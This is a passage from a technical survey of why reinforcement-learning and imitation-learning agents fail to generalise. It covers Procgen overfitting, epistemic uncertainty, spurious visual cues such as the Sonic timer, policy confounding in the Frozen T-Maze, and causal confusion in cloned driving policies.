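Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so they may address much the same cause. The comparison slightly favours randomness, because the agents given randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with an L2 penalty. Randomness had helped less in the maze study, where random starts during training raised test scores slightly but agents could still memorise random rewards.

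### Scores on Procgen

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones. Larger networks did better on new levels.

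One experiment used a fixed order of levels, as many Atari games do. The agent always began on the same level and had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then chose the sequence of levels at random, its performance collapsed, which showed that it had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

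The usual 200 training levels apply to Procgen's easy setting, while the hard one allows 500. To compare games, researchers convert a raw score $R$ to

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

where 0 is about what an agent could earn without seeing the screen and 1 is about the best possible score. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, raised the average on new easy levels from 0.42 to 0.64, which matched or beat the best methods of the time. Their network was wider and received the last 16 screens instead of one.

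Later gains have come from how the network processes the image. In *Impoola* (2025), Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues used a network that averages each visual feature over the whole screen before choosing an action. It outperformed larger networks, particularly on new levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues also used sharper images. With each network at its best settings, the averaging network scored 28% higher than the standard one.

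These averages can hide games in which an agent has learned nothing that transfers to new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play. In Heist, where completing a level earns 10 points and anything else scores zero, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play. Keshari's agents are weaker than the best on the benchmark, but the original Procgen agents also scored close to random play on new Heist levels.

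In recent work, agents still do much better on new levels when they train on more levels. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained agents on generated levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Agents rewarded only for progress and winning won 9.1% of the new levels after training on 100, and 64.8% after training on 50,000. With an extra reward for coins and power-ups, the figure rose from 20.2% to 85.5% over the same increase in training levels. These figures overstate how reliably the agents win, since a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded.

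Training on more levels didn't always help. Agents with an extra reward for killing enemies won 82.3% of the time after training on 10,000 levels but 68.0% after training on 50,000. All the agents had the same total training time, so those with more levels practised less on each, which may explain the drop.

### When the agent can't tell which level it is in

An agent can overfit to the levels it trained on, much as a classifier can overfit to its training photographs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that agents face an additional difficulty, because a limited set of levels also changes which behaviour is best.

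One example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map, which always marks the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so using the map is the better policy there. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows, but training gave it no reason to do so.

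A task is fully observed if the current observation contains everything needed to choose the best action, and partially observed otherwise. The zoo is fully observed because the map shows where the otters are. But a robot that has learned from only a few zoos can't tell which of several ways of reading a new map is correct, so the correct one is in effect hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the missing information is a gap in knowledge.

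Let $D$ be the evidence from the training levels and $M$ a possible environment that fits it. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the policy's expected reward at test time is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

The best policy has to do well on average across the environments that remain possible, without information about which one is real. Ordinary training instead selects the policy that does best on the training levels.

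Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. The agent receives a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture. The game ends when the agent guesses correctly or after 20 steps.

Suppose that, for a new picture, the evidence from training gives a 90% chance of "shirt" and a 10% chance of "coat". A classifier with a single guess should choose "shirt". An agent with several guesses has better options:

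| Rule | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 2.0 |
| Guess "shirt" 90% of the time and "coat" 10% | 0.9 |
| Guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% | 0.6 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.1 |

The first rule has a 10% chance of making the same mistake 20 times. The last rule, process of elimination, is the best possible but requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses.

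The third rule is the best one without memory. If such a policy guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, and $y$ is correct, it makes $1/\pi_y - 1$ wrong guesses on average (ignoring the time limit). With $p_y$ as the chance that $y$ is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y p_y \left(\frac{1}{\pi_y} - 1\right)$$

Since the probabilities $\pi_y$ add up to 1, this sum is smallest when $p_y / \pi_y^2$ is the same for every label. The best $\pi_y$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Here the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives 75% and 25%.

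The agent has learned the label of each training picture and gives it all the probability, so the four rules behave identically and get the same training score, even though only some of them cope with mistakes. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 such pictures with a standard algorithm, it learned to repeat its first guess. Two variants, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that used elimination, had the same training score but did better on new pictures.

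When an agent is unsure which environment it is in, its best action may be one that is not the best in any of them. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action A earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. A and B each lose half a point on average, so an agent that can't tell the environments apart should wait. But an agent that knew the environment would never wait, so learning to act perfectly in each one would not teach it to wait when it is unsure.

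Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalises differences between them, and combines them so that an action stays available if any one policy gives it a high probability. On new levels, LEEP beat standard training in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In the Maze game with only 50 training levels, standard training produced a policy that did worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, and LEEP avoided this. These results support the argument, though LEEP covers only a few of the possible environments.

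Keshari's measurements also fit the argument. In the game Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they chose actions at random according to their learned probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took their most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. The agents may have kept repeating a move that failed, like the agent that always guesses "shirt", but Keshari did not isolate the cause. In another game, Fruitbot, however, always taking the most probable action worked better.

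Randomness is only a rough substitute for handling uncertainty, which may be why it helped so much in CoinRun and less elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. Memory should help more, because it lets an agent learn from what has already failed. The gains from giving a network 16 screens are some evidence for this, but Jesson and Jiang found that a similar change did not help PPO, the standard training algorithm on Procgen.

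### New levels and new kinds of level

The new levels in the CoinRun and Procgen tests come from the same generator as the training levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, call success on such levels within-task generalisation and distinguish it from out-of-task generalisation, in which the simulator changes. Within-task generalisation can be easy, as in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a simulated two-part pendulum upwards and about ten training seeds were enough.

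*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained for 30 million steps in a single simulated environment and then tested in environments with a different mass, friction or gravity. Their scores stayed high in training and low in the changed environments, and further training brought no noticeable improvement.

Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Niels Justesen and colleagues, in which agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels.

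The CoinRun agent with the deeper network and an unbounded supply of training levels solved 98.3% of new levels, which it can't have done by memorising layouts. But the generator had placed the coin at the far right of every level, so fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in all two million training levels. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents often ran past it.

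## Reinforcement learning agents that rely on background and screen details

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained to play *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied on the panel in the top left corner of the screen that shows the score and the time, even though it has no effect on how the character moves. The agents trained on 47 levels and earned rewards for moving to the right. In saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, the timer stood out.

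The timer is useful because the game is deterministic. The same button presses from the same start always bring the character to the same place at the same moment, so the time is a good clue to where the character is and which button to press next. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

Song and colleagues also did the reverse. They covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured the average reward on 11 unseen levels:

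| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard hidden |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 |

The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains of 8% and 11% are probably real, though modest. Hiding the panel left other clues in place. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, and the background scrolls left as the character runs right, so its position also correlates with progress through the level.

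### Many screens for the same game

New levels of a real game usually differ in both layout and appearance, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. Song and colleagues therefore built families of levels that share the same dynamics and differ only in what the agent sees. They call a failure in this setting observational overfitting.

Let $s$ be the underlying state of the game, such as the positions and speeds of the objects. In level $\theta$, the agent doesn't receive $s$ but the observation

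$$o = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

The function $f$ is the same in every level, while $g_\theta$ changes from level to level. The function $h$ combines the two, in these experiments by putting them side by side. One can think of $f$ as drawing the character and the obstacles, and $g_\theta$ as drawing the scenery.

Both parts depend on $s$, so within one level the scenery can indicate the right action as well as the character does. This makes the scenery a spurious feature. Some earlier benchmarks used changing backgrounds that had little or no link to progress, so an agent had less to gain from using those backgrounds. A policy that ignores $g_\theta$ earns the same reward in every level, so its generalisation gap is zero.

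### Why one level allows many perfect policies

The linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, illustrates the ambiguity. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the best action is a fixed matrix $P$ times the state, $a = Ps$. Suppose the agent sees $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, where $W_c$ is the same in every level and $W_\theta$ is chosen at random for each level. Each observation contains all the information in $s$, because $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$.

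Now take a policy that puts a weight of $\alpha$ on the constant part and $1 - \alpha$ on the part that changes:

$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = \alpha P s + (1-\alpha) P s = P s$$

The action is right for any $\alpha$, so many policies are perfect on a single level. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is generally mostly unrelated to the right action. Only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ works on every level, and the training reward does not favour it over the others.

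The learner's inductive bias has to decide, as it did for the 50 cows on grass and 50 camels on sand. An idealised one-dimensional version illustrates how the result depends on the number of training levels, $n$. Let the state be a single number $s$, and let the right action equal $s$. In level $i$, the agent sees $s$ itself and also the vector $s\,u_i$, where $u_i$ has length 1 and points in a direction specific to that level. Assume that all these directions are perpendicular to one another. A linear policy with weight $w$ on the constant part and weights $v$ on the rest takes the action

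$$a = (w + v \cdot u_i)\, s$$

It is perfect in all $n$ levels if $w + v \cdot u_i = 1$ for each of them. The smallest $v$ that achieves this has a component of $1 - w$ along each of the $n$ directions, so the squared norm of all the weights is

$$w^2 + n(1-w)^2$$

The derivative, $2w - 2n(1-w)$, is zero at

$$w = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

In a new level with another perpendicular direction, $v$ contributes nothing and the action is $\frac{n}{n+1}s$. The smallest-norm policy therefore produces half the right action after one training level and nine tenths of it after nine, although it was perfect in training both times. Each added level reduces the norm needed to fit the training data through the constant part, relative to fitting it through scenery, because the same weight on the constant part works in every level but each level's scenery needs its own weight.

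This is only an illustration, but Song and colleagues prove that the same fraction applies to a one-step control problem with high-dimensional states and perpendicular training levels. After one training level, the smallest-norm policy's cost in new levels is about a quarter of the cost of doing nothing, and after nine it is about a hundredth. Random starting weights add to the error. Most directions in a large observation never occur in training, so gradient descent leaves the weights along them at their starting values, which disturb the action when a new level uses those directions.

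In the full problem, where the controller acts over many steps, the generalisation gap also grew with the amount of irrelevant detail, roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions in $g_\theta(s)$. Four times as many dimensions would therefore about double the gap. Neither the one-step theory nor the fraction $\frac{n}{n+1}$ predicts this growth. Song and colleagues suspect that the more complicated shape of the full problem's cost function leads training to solutions that transfer less well, but they haven't proved it.

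### Larger networks that memorise less

Song and colleagues found that larger networks mostly overfit less, even though they have more room to store what is peculiar to each level. In the linear problem, they replaced the policy's single matrix with a product of several matrices. A product of matrices is still one matrix, so the new policy could represent nothing that the old one couldn't. Yet the generalisation gap shrank, and so did the norm of the combined matrix. The extra parameters had changed which of the perfect policies gradient descent reached.

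The results were less uniform for nonlinear networks. The researchers applied the same construction to simulated physical tasks, with ten training levels each. Extra layers helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, if the network used the smooth tanh function. Extra width helped in Swimmer if the network used ReLU. Too many tanh layers could make it hard for the agent to learn even the training levels.

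For convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state into an image, with one half drawn by $f$ and the other by $g_\theta$. Three networks ranked in the same order on these images as in CoinRun, with the largest doing best in new levels. The researchers then showed the networks only the half drawn by $g_\theta$, so that the only way to succeed was to memorise each level's code. With the linear control problem underneath, the limits were as follows:

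| Network | Parameters | Memorised | Failed to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none | 2 levels |

The network with the most parameters memorised the least. But IMPALA has only 4% more parameters than NatureCNN, which can hardly explain a fall from 30 levels to two. Song and colleagues suggest that the residual blocks in the IMPALA networks, in which groups of layers add their output to their input, make memorising harder to learn. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of architecture than about the effect of size. In the earlier maze experiments with random rewards, larger convolutional networks did memorise more.

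Cobbe and colleagues ran a cleaner test of network size on Procgen. They kept the IMPALA design but multiplied its number of channels by two and by four, which multiplies the parameters by about four and 16. The larger networks learned faster and did significantly better in new levels. However, Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so the gain may not come from ignoring scenery.

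Larger networks don't always help, either. Song and colleagues trained several standard image classifiers as CoinRun agents on 100 levels. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored 10.0 on those levels, but 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new ones. Jesson and Jiang hypothesise that larger networks have often disappointed in reinforcement learning because an agent collects its own data, though they did not test this directly. If the agent keeps collecting much the same experience, a larger network may just memorise the repetitions.

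### Why image classifiers gave the opposite result

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger image classifiers did worse than smaller ones on minority groups when training counted examples from those groups more heavily. The two findings are compatible, because training that favours small weights and little memorisation can lead a model to use either feature, depending on how the training data are arranged.

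In Waterbirds, one rule about backgrounds fits all the images but the exceptions, so a model that uses it has only those to memorise. In Song's levels, the link between scenery and state differs from level to level, so a policy that uses the scenery has to memorise a separate rule for each one. A policy that uses the core feature, which stays constant across levels, needs only one rule and so has less to memorise.

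The core features also differ, since $f(s)$ reveals the state exactly in Song's construction, whereas the theory of Sagawa and colleagues assumes a noisy core feature. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature in their simulations with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group, and a large model scored best.

The comparisons also use different measures. Song and colleagues averaged rewards over new levels, whereas the harm in the image classifiers appeared only in the worst-group error.

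If this explanation is right, a larger network does not particularly protect an agent against a spurious feature that works the same way in every training level, such as the coin's constant position at the far right in CoinRun. Neither study tested this prediction.

### Irrelevant and spurious features

The timer in *Sonic* was a useful clue in training, but an agent can also fail because it responds to a detail it never needed. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) distinguish these failures in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call a feature irrelevant if it should not affect the choice of action, and spurious if it was also correlated with success during training.

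The first example is a small maze in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. In training, the key and door were red when the door was at the north end of a wall, green when it was in the centre and blue when it was at the south end. In the test they were always grey. Colour is irrelevant because it never affects how the maze works, and it is also spurious because it was correlated with the door's position in training.

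The agents had two parts, an encoder that turns the picture into a list of numbers and a decision part that turns those numbers into an action. To measure each part's share of the loss, the researchers retrained only the decision part in the test mazes. Any improvement counted as the decision part's share, and any further improvement from also retraining the encoder counted as the encoder's share. They scaled the rewards so that the loss is at most 1.

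| What the agent sees | Loss in training mazes | Loss in test mazes | Decision part's share | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full picture | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Colours, with false doors hiding the real one | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Key and door always in grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second agent could use only the colour, so it was bound to fail on grey doors. The first agent is more informative because it could have used the door's position. Most of its loss came from the decision part, although the share varied widely between runs. Its encoder gave quite different outputs for mazes that differed only in colour, so a grey door in a familiar place was effectively a new situation for the agent.

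In their second example, Hüyük and colleagues test each kind of feature separately in the video game Pong. They made the game deterministic and added a bar that counts the frames, which works like the timer in *Sonic*. They also added artificial pictures that encode the state of the game in one of two ways, chosen at random for each game. The pictures serve as $g_\theta$.

| What the agent sees | Loss from new starting positions | Loss with new artificial pictures |
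|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Frame counter only | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Game and artificial pictures | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Game only | 0.00 | 0.01 |

All four agents had almost no loss in training. The agent with only the counter had in effect learned which move to make at each count, and this failed when the game began from a different position. For the agent that saw everything, retraining only the decision part recovered nearly all the loss in both tests. Its encoder had kept the necessary information about the ball and paddles, but the decision part also depended on other information. Retraining only the last layer also worked for a Waterbirds classifier, perhaps for a similar reason.

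Hüyük and colleagues tried to make the encoder in the maze leave out unnecessary details by reducing the number of channels in its output from 64, but the total loss didn't improve. The decision part's share of the loss fell, while the encoder's share rose because the encoder increasingly kept the colour and dropped the position of the door. A smaller representation has to leave something out, but the training reward did not favour leaving out the colour.

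*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) proposes restricting which pixels the agent relies on. The method computes a saliency map during training, masks the less important pixels, and penalises the agent if this changes its estimate of future reward. It assumes that the first saliency maps are reasonably good. In a game like *Sonic*, where saliency maps have highlighted the timer, the penalty might strengthen the agent's reliance on the timer.

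### Visual distractors in recent agents

Recent agents still fail when only the appearance of a scene changes. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, in clean scenes, then tested them without further training on new colours, lighting, camera positions and background videos. The agent TD-MPC2 learns quickly in clean scenes and plans by predicting several steps ahead. Its normalised score fell to about 0.05 when a video covered everything except the body, and to about 0.32 under the harder changes of background colour or light colour.

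SimGRL, an agent trained with varied images laid over the scene, still scored about 0.79 in the same video test. The physics was identical, so the difference in scores came from how the agents processed the picture. SimGRL had almost no advantage in a set of robot-arm tasks that changed several aspects of the scene together, where it averaged 40.3 points against 40.2 for TD-MPC2.

These failures are closer to those caused by irrelevant details than to reliance on the *Sonic* timer. The clean scenes never showed a street or a crowd behind the walker, so an agent could learn neither to use one as a clue nor to ignore it. Park and colleagues add that planning can make the errors worse, because an agent that misreads the current image bases all its predictions of later steps on that mistake.

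In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) studied how visual changes affect an agent's encoder. They trained an agent on a simple platform game with a fixed appearance, then froze its encoder. Keeping the game state the same, they changed the background, added figures that resembled the agent's character, or changed the character's texture. They then compared the encoder's average output with its average in training. Between 85% and 96% of the squared size of the shift lay along the ten directions in which the training outputs had varied most.

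Because the appearance was fixed in training, the variation along these directions came from things that matter to the task, such as the character's position and the layout. A new background therefore changes the encoder's output in much the same way as a new game situation does, and the decision part may respond with an action that suits some other situation. This fits the Pong result, in which the decision part accounted for nearly all the loss of the agent that saw everything.

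Zelezetsky and colleagues then added random noise along the leading directions while the agent trained, so that the decision part learned to tolerate such shifts. The agent's best average reward under changed appearances rose by up to 20%, whereas equal noise in all directions lowered it. The benefit shrank when they inverted all the colours or changed the background, the other figures and the character together. Those larger changes moved the encoder's output in directions in which it had hardly varied during training.

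## Correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, an agent collects its own training data by acting, so a change in its policy changes what it observes. Early in training, it tries many actions and visits many places. Once its policy settles, it repeats a few trajectories (sequences of observations and actions), and things that used to vary independently start to occur together. The agent can then rely on a correlation that no developer put into the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

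### The Frozen T-Maze

The paper's main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches a green or purple signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for each step. It always observes its location and can remember past observations. Because it sees the signal only at the start, it would seem to need to remember the signal all the way to the goal.

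Several routes are equally short. But suppose the agent gets into the habit of taking the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. If the signals are equally likely and it follows this habit with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{upper path}) = \frac{0.5\,p}{0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p)} = p$$

At $p = 0.5$, the location gives no information about the signal. At $p = 0.99$, only one trip in 100 along the upper path contradicts the rule that the upper path means green. These trips are the minority group, and the agent produces fewer of them as its policy settles. At $p = 1$ there are none, and remembering the signal no longer earns extra reward.

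To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that saw green and slid onto the lower path then goes to the purple goal. For agents trained with PPO, the average reward in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they had committed to their paths.

The researchers also flipped the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions in the top right of the maze, near the end of the route. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start. The agent had therefore learned to use the core feature and later stopped using it.

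### Representations that work under only one policy

A state representation $\Phi(s)$ keeps some of the variables in the state $s$ and ignores the rest. (In the maze, the state includes everything the agent has observed and done so far.) The representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, whatever the agent does. For every state and action,

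$$R(s, a) = R(\Phi(s), a), \qquad \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid s, a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $R$ is the reward. The smallest Markov representation of the maze consists of the signal and the current location.

A representation is $\pi$-Markov if it is enough for these predictions as long as the agent follows policy $\pi$. The equations then have to hold only for the states $\mathcal{S}^\pi$ that the policy visits and the actions it takes there:

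$$R(s, a) = R^\pi(\Phi(s), a), \qquad \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid s, a) = \Pr{}^{\pi}(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s), a)$$

$$\text{for } s, s' \in \mathcal{S}^\pi \text{ and } \pi(a \mid s) > 0$$

Under the one-path-per-colour policy, the location alone meets this condition from the first step onwards.

Policy confounding is the difference between observing a location and being put there. Causal inference marks the second case with the operator $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. Suau and colleagues count a representation as confounded if, for some state and action,

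$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next representation. An agent that follows its habit always earns 1 point at the green goal. An agent that someone has placed there earns or loses a point, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable from a smallest Markov representation, the reduced representation is confounded.

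The policy acts as a common cause because it influences both current and later observations. In the second environment, Key2Door, for example, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. A policy that always fetches the key first causes the agent both to have the key and to be near the door. Being near the door then predicts having the key, although standing there doesn't provide one. The timer in *Sonic* became a useful clue in the same way.

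### Keeping other trajectories in the training data

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tested all make the training trajectories more varied. PPO, an on-policy method, learns only from data that the current policy has just collected. DQN, an off-policy method, also learns from experiences collected under earlier policies, which it stores in a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, DQN did well in both the original and the changed versions of all three test environments. When the buffer kept only the latest 10,000, DQN's score in the icy maze fell during training, because the buffer soon held little besides experiences from the agent's settled routine.

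Random actions helped in two of the three environments. PPO kept its score in the icy maze when random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices, but the same approach failed in Key2Door. Calculations in a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. The agent starts near the key, so even if it moves completely at random, it has the key on 83% of its visits to location 6, next to the door.

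The follow-up examines a different remedy, which changes how strongly each experience affects the policy. The advantage of an action is the total reward expected after it, minus the average expected from the agent's representation of the situation. The table assumes that the agent represents only its location, and gives the advantage of moving right at location 6, towards the door:

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
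|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Training on the raw expected reward gives every routine success a weight of 1. Training on the advantage reduces that weight almost to zero and gives the rare failures a large weight. Agents trained on the advantage did well in the changed versions of all three environments, while those trained on the raw expected reward did poorly. A skilled agent almost never reaches the door without the key, so the benefit probably comes mainly from reducing the weight of routine successes.

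PPO normally uses advantages too, but most implementations rescale them within each batch of data, which removes this effect. In Key2Door, rescaling made the agents fail again, so it may explain PPO's earlier failures. Larger batches helped agents trained on the raw expected reward in two environments but had little effect in the icy maze.

Suau and colleagues designed all three environments to expose the problem, and they draw no conclusions about more complex ones. They do cite some evidence from richer settings. In a 2023 study by Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues, well-trained agents controlling simulated bodies did badly when they started from positions that their own policies would not have reached.

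### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. The expert's behaviour creates correlations in the training data, and these can break when the learner takes over.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the first drives worse despite having more information, because it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

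The driver's previous action can play the same role as the light. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 frames. A rule that repeats the previous action is right in 98% of recorded frames, but a car that starts with the brake on and follows this rule will never move. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

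De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on held-out data more accurately but scored lower when they played.

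For more realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues point to results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in a video game from overhead images. One policy also received the car's recent path:

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

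The policy with history predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse on every measure. The figures for interventions and collisions varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A car's speed can have the same effect. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) found that some driving policies in simulated towns stopped and then failed to start again. In the recorded driving, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so low speed predicts not accelerating. The share of runs that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, because the extra data mostly showed more of the same behaviour. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image raised the success rate in a new town and new weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in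 regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs matter. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, run it with different inputs visible, and keep the set of visible inputs that earns the most reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. The method needs a representation that separates relevant from irrelevant inputs, and their tests used a misleading input they had added on purpose.

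### Why the environment need not change

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They found no confounder in the strict sense, meaning a common cause that the learner can't observe, in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent that policy. They attribute the failure to feedback, in which the learner's mistakes change its later inputs.

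Suppose a policy trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. If it recovers every time, it makes about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. If the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where every later action is wrong, the expected number is about $\frac{1}{2}T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1. The DAgger algorithm reduces this growth by having the expert give the correct actions for situations the policy reaches, but experts are often unavailable for this.

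Spencer and colleagues seem right about the strict meaning of "confounder", but on both accounts the policy relies on a feature that predicts the right action only while the expert is in control. Feedback also explains why testing on randomly held-out data doesn't reveal the fault, since every previous action in that data is the expert's.

Distribution shift usually comes from a change in the environment, such as a new scanner in a hospital or new scenery in a game. A cloned driver can face a shift and fail even on the same roads, in the same car and under the same traffic rules, because its own actions determine which situations it meets.

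Suau and colleagues make a similar distinction with the term "out-of-trajectory generalisation", which means coping with trajectories that were possible in the training environment but not normally taken by the agent's policy. They imagine an office robot that always makes copies when it enters the printer room. One day the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. The blocked corridor is a change, as the ice was, but it only sends the robot along a route that was always open. A wet floor that the robot never encountered in training would be an ordinary distribution shift.

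### Recent driving systems and robots

Driving systems that use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path still have this problem. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, say such systems drive "by inertia" because they rely more on the car's own motion than on the scene. They blame datasets dominated by straight driving and designs that mix the two kinds of information early. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a system can get competitive driving scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions alone, and calls shortcut learning an open challenge.

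Some robot policies copy their previous actions, but others use them too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well one action predicts the next. In older policies, which output a single best guess, actions were more predictable from previous ones than in human demonstrations. In diffusion policies, a newer type that generates actions by gradually removing noise, they were much less predictable than in the demonstrations.

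Robot policies that see past images can still misuse them. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion policies on four real tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Average success was 14.4% for policies that saw only the present and 12.8% for policies that also saw past images. In a task that involved moving marshmallows, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

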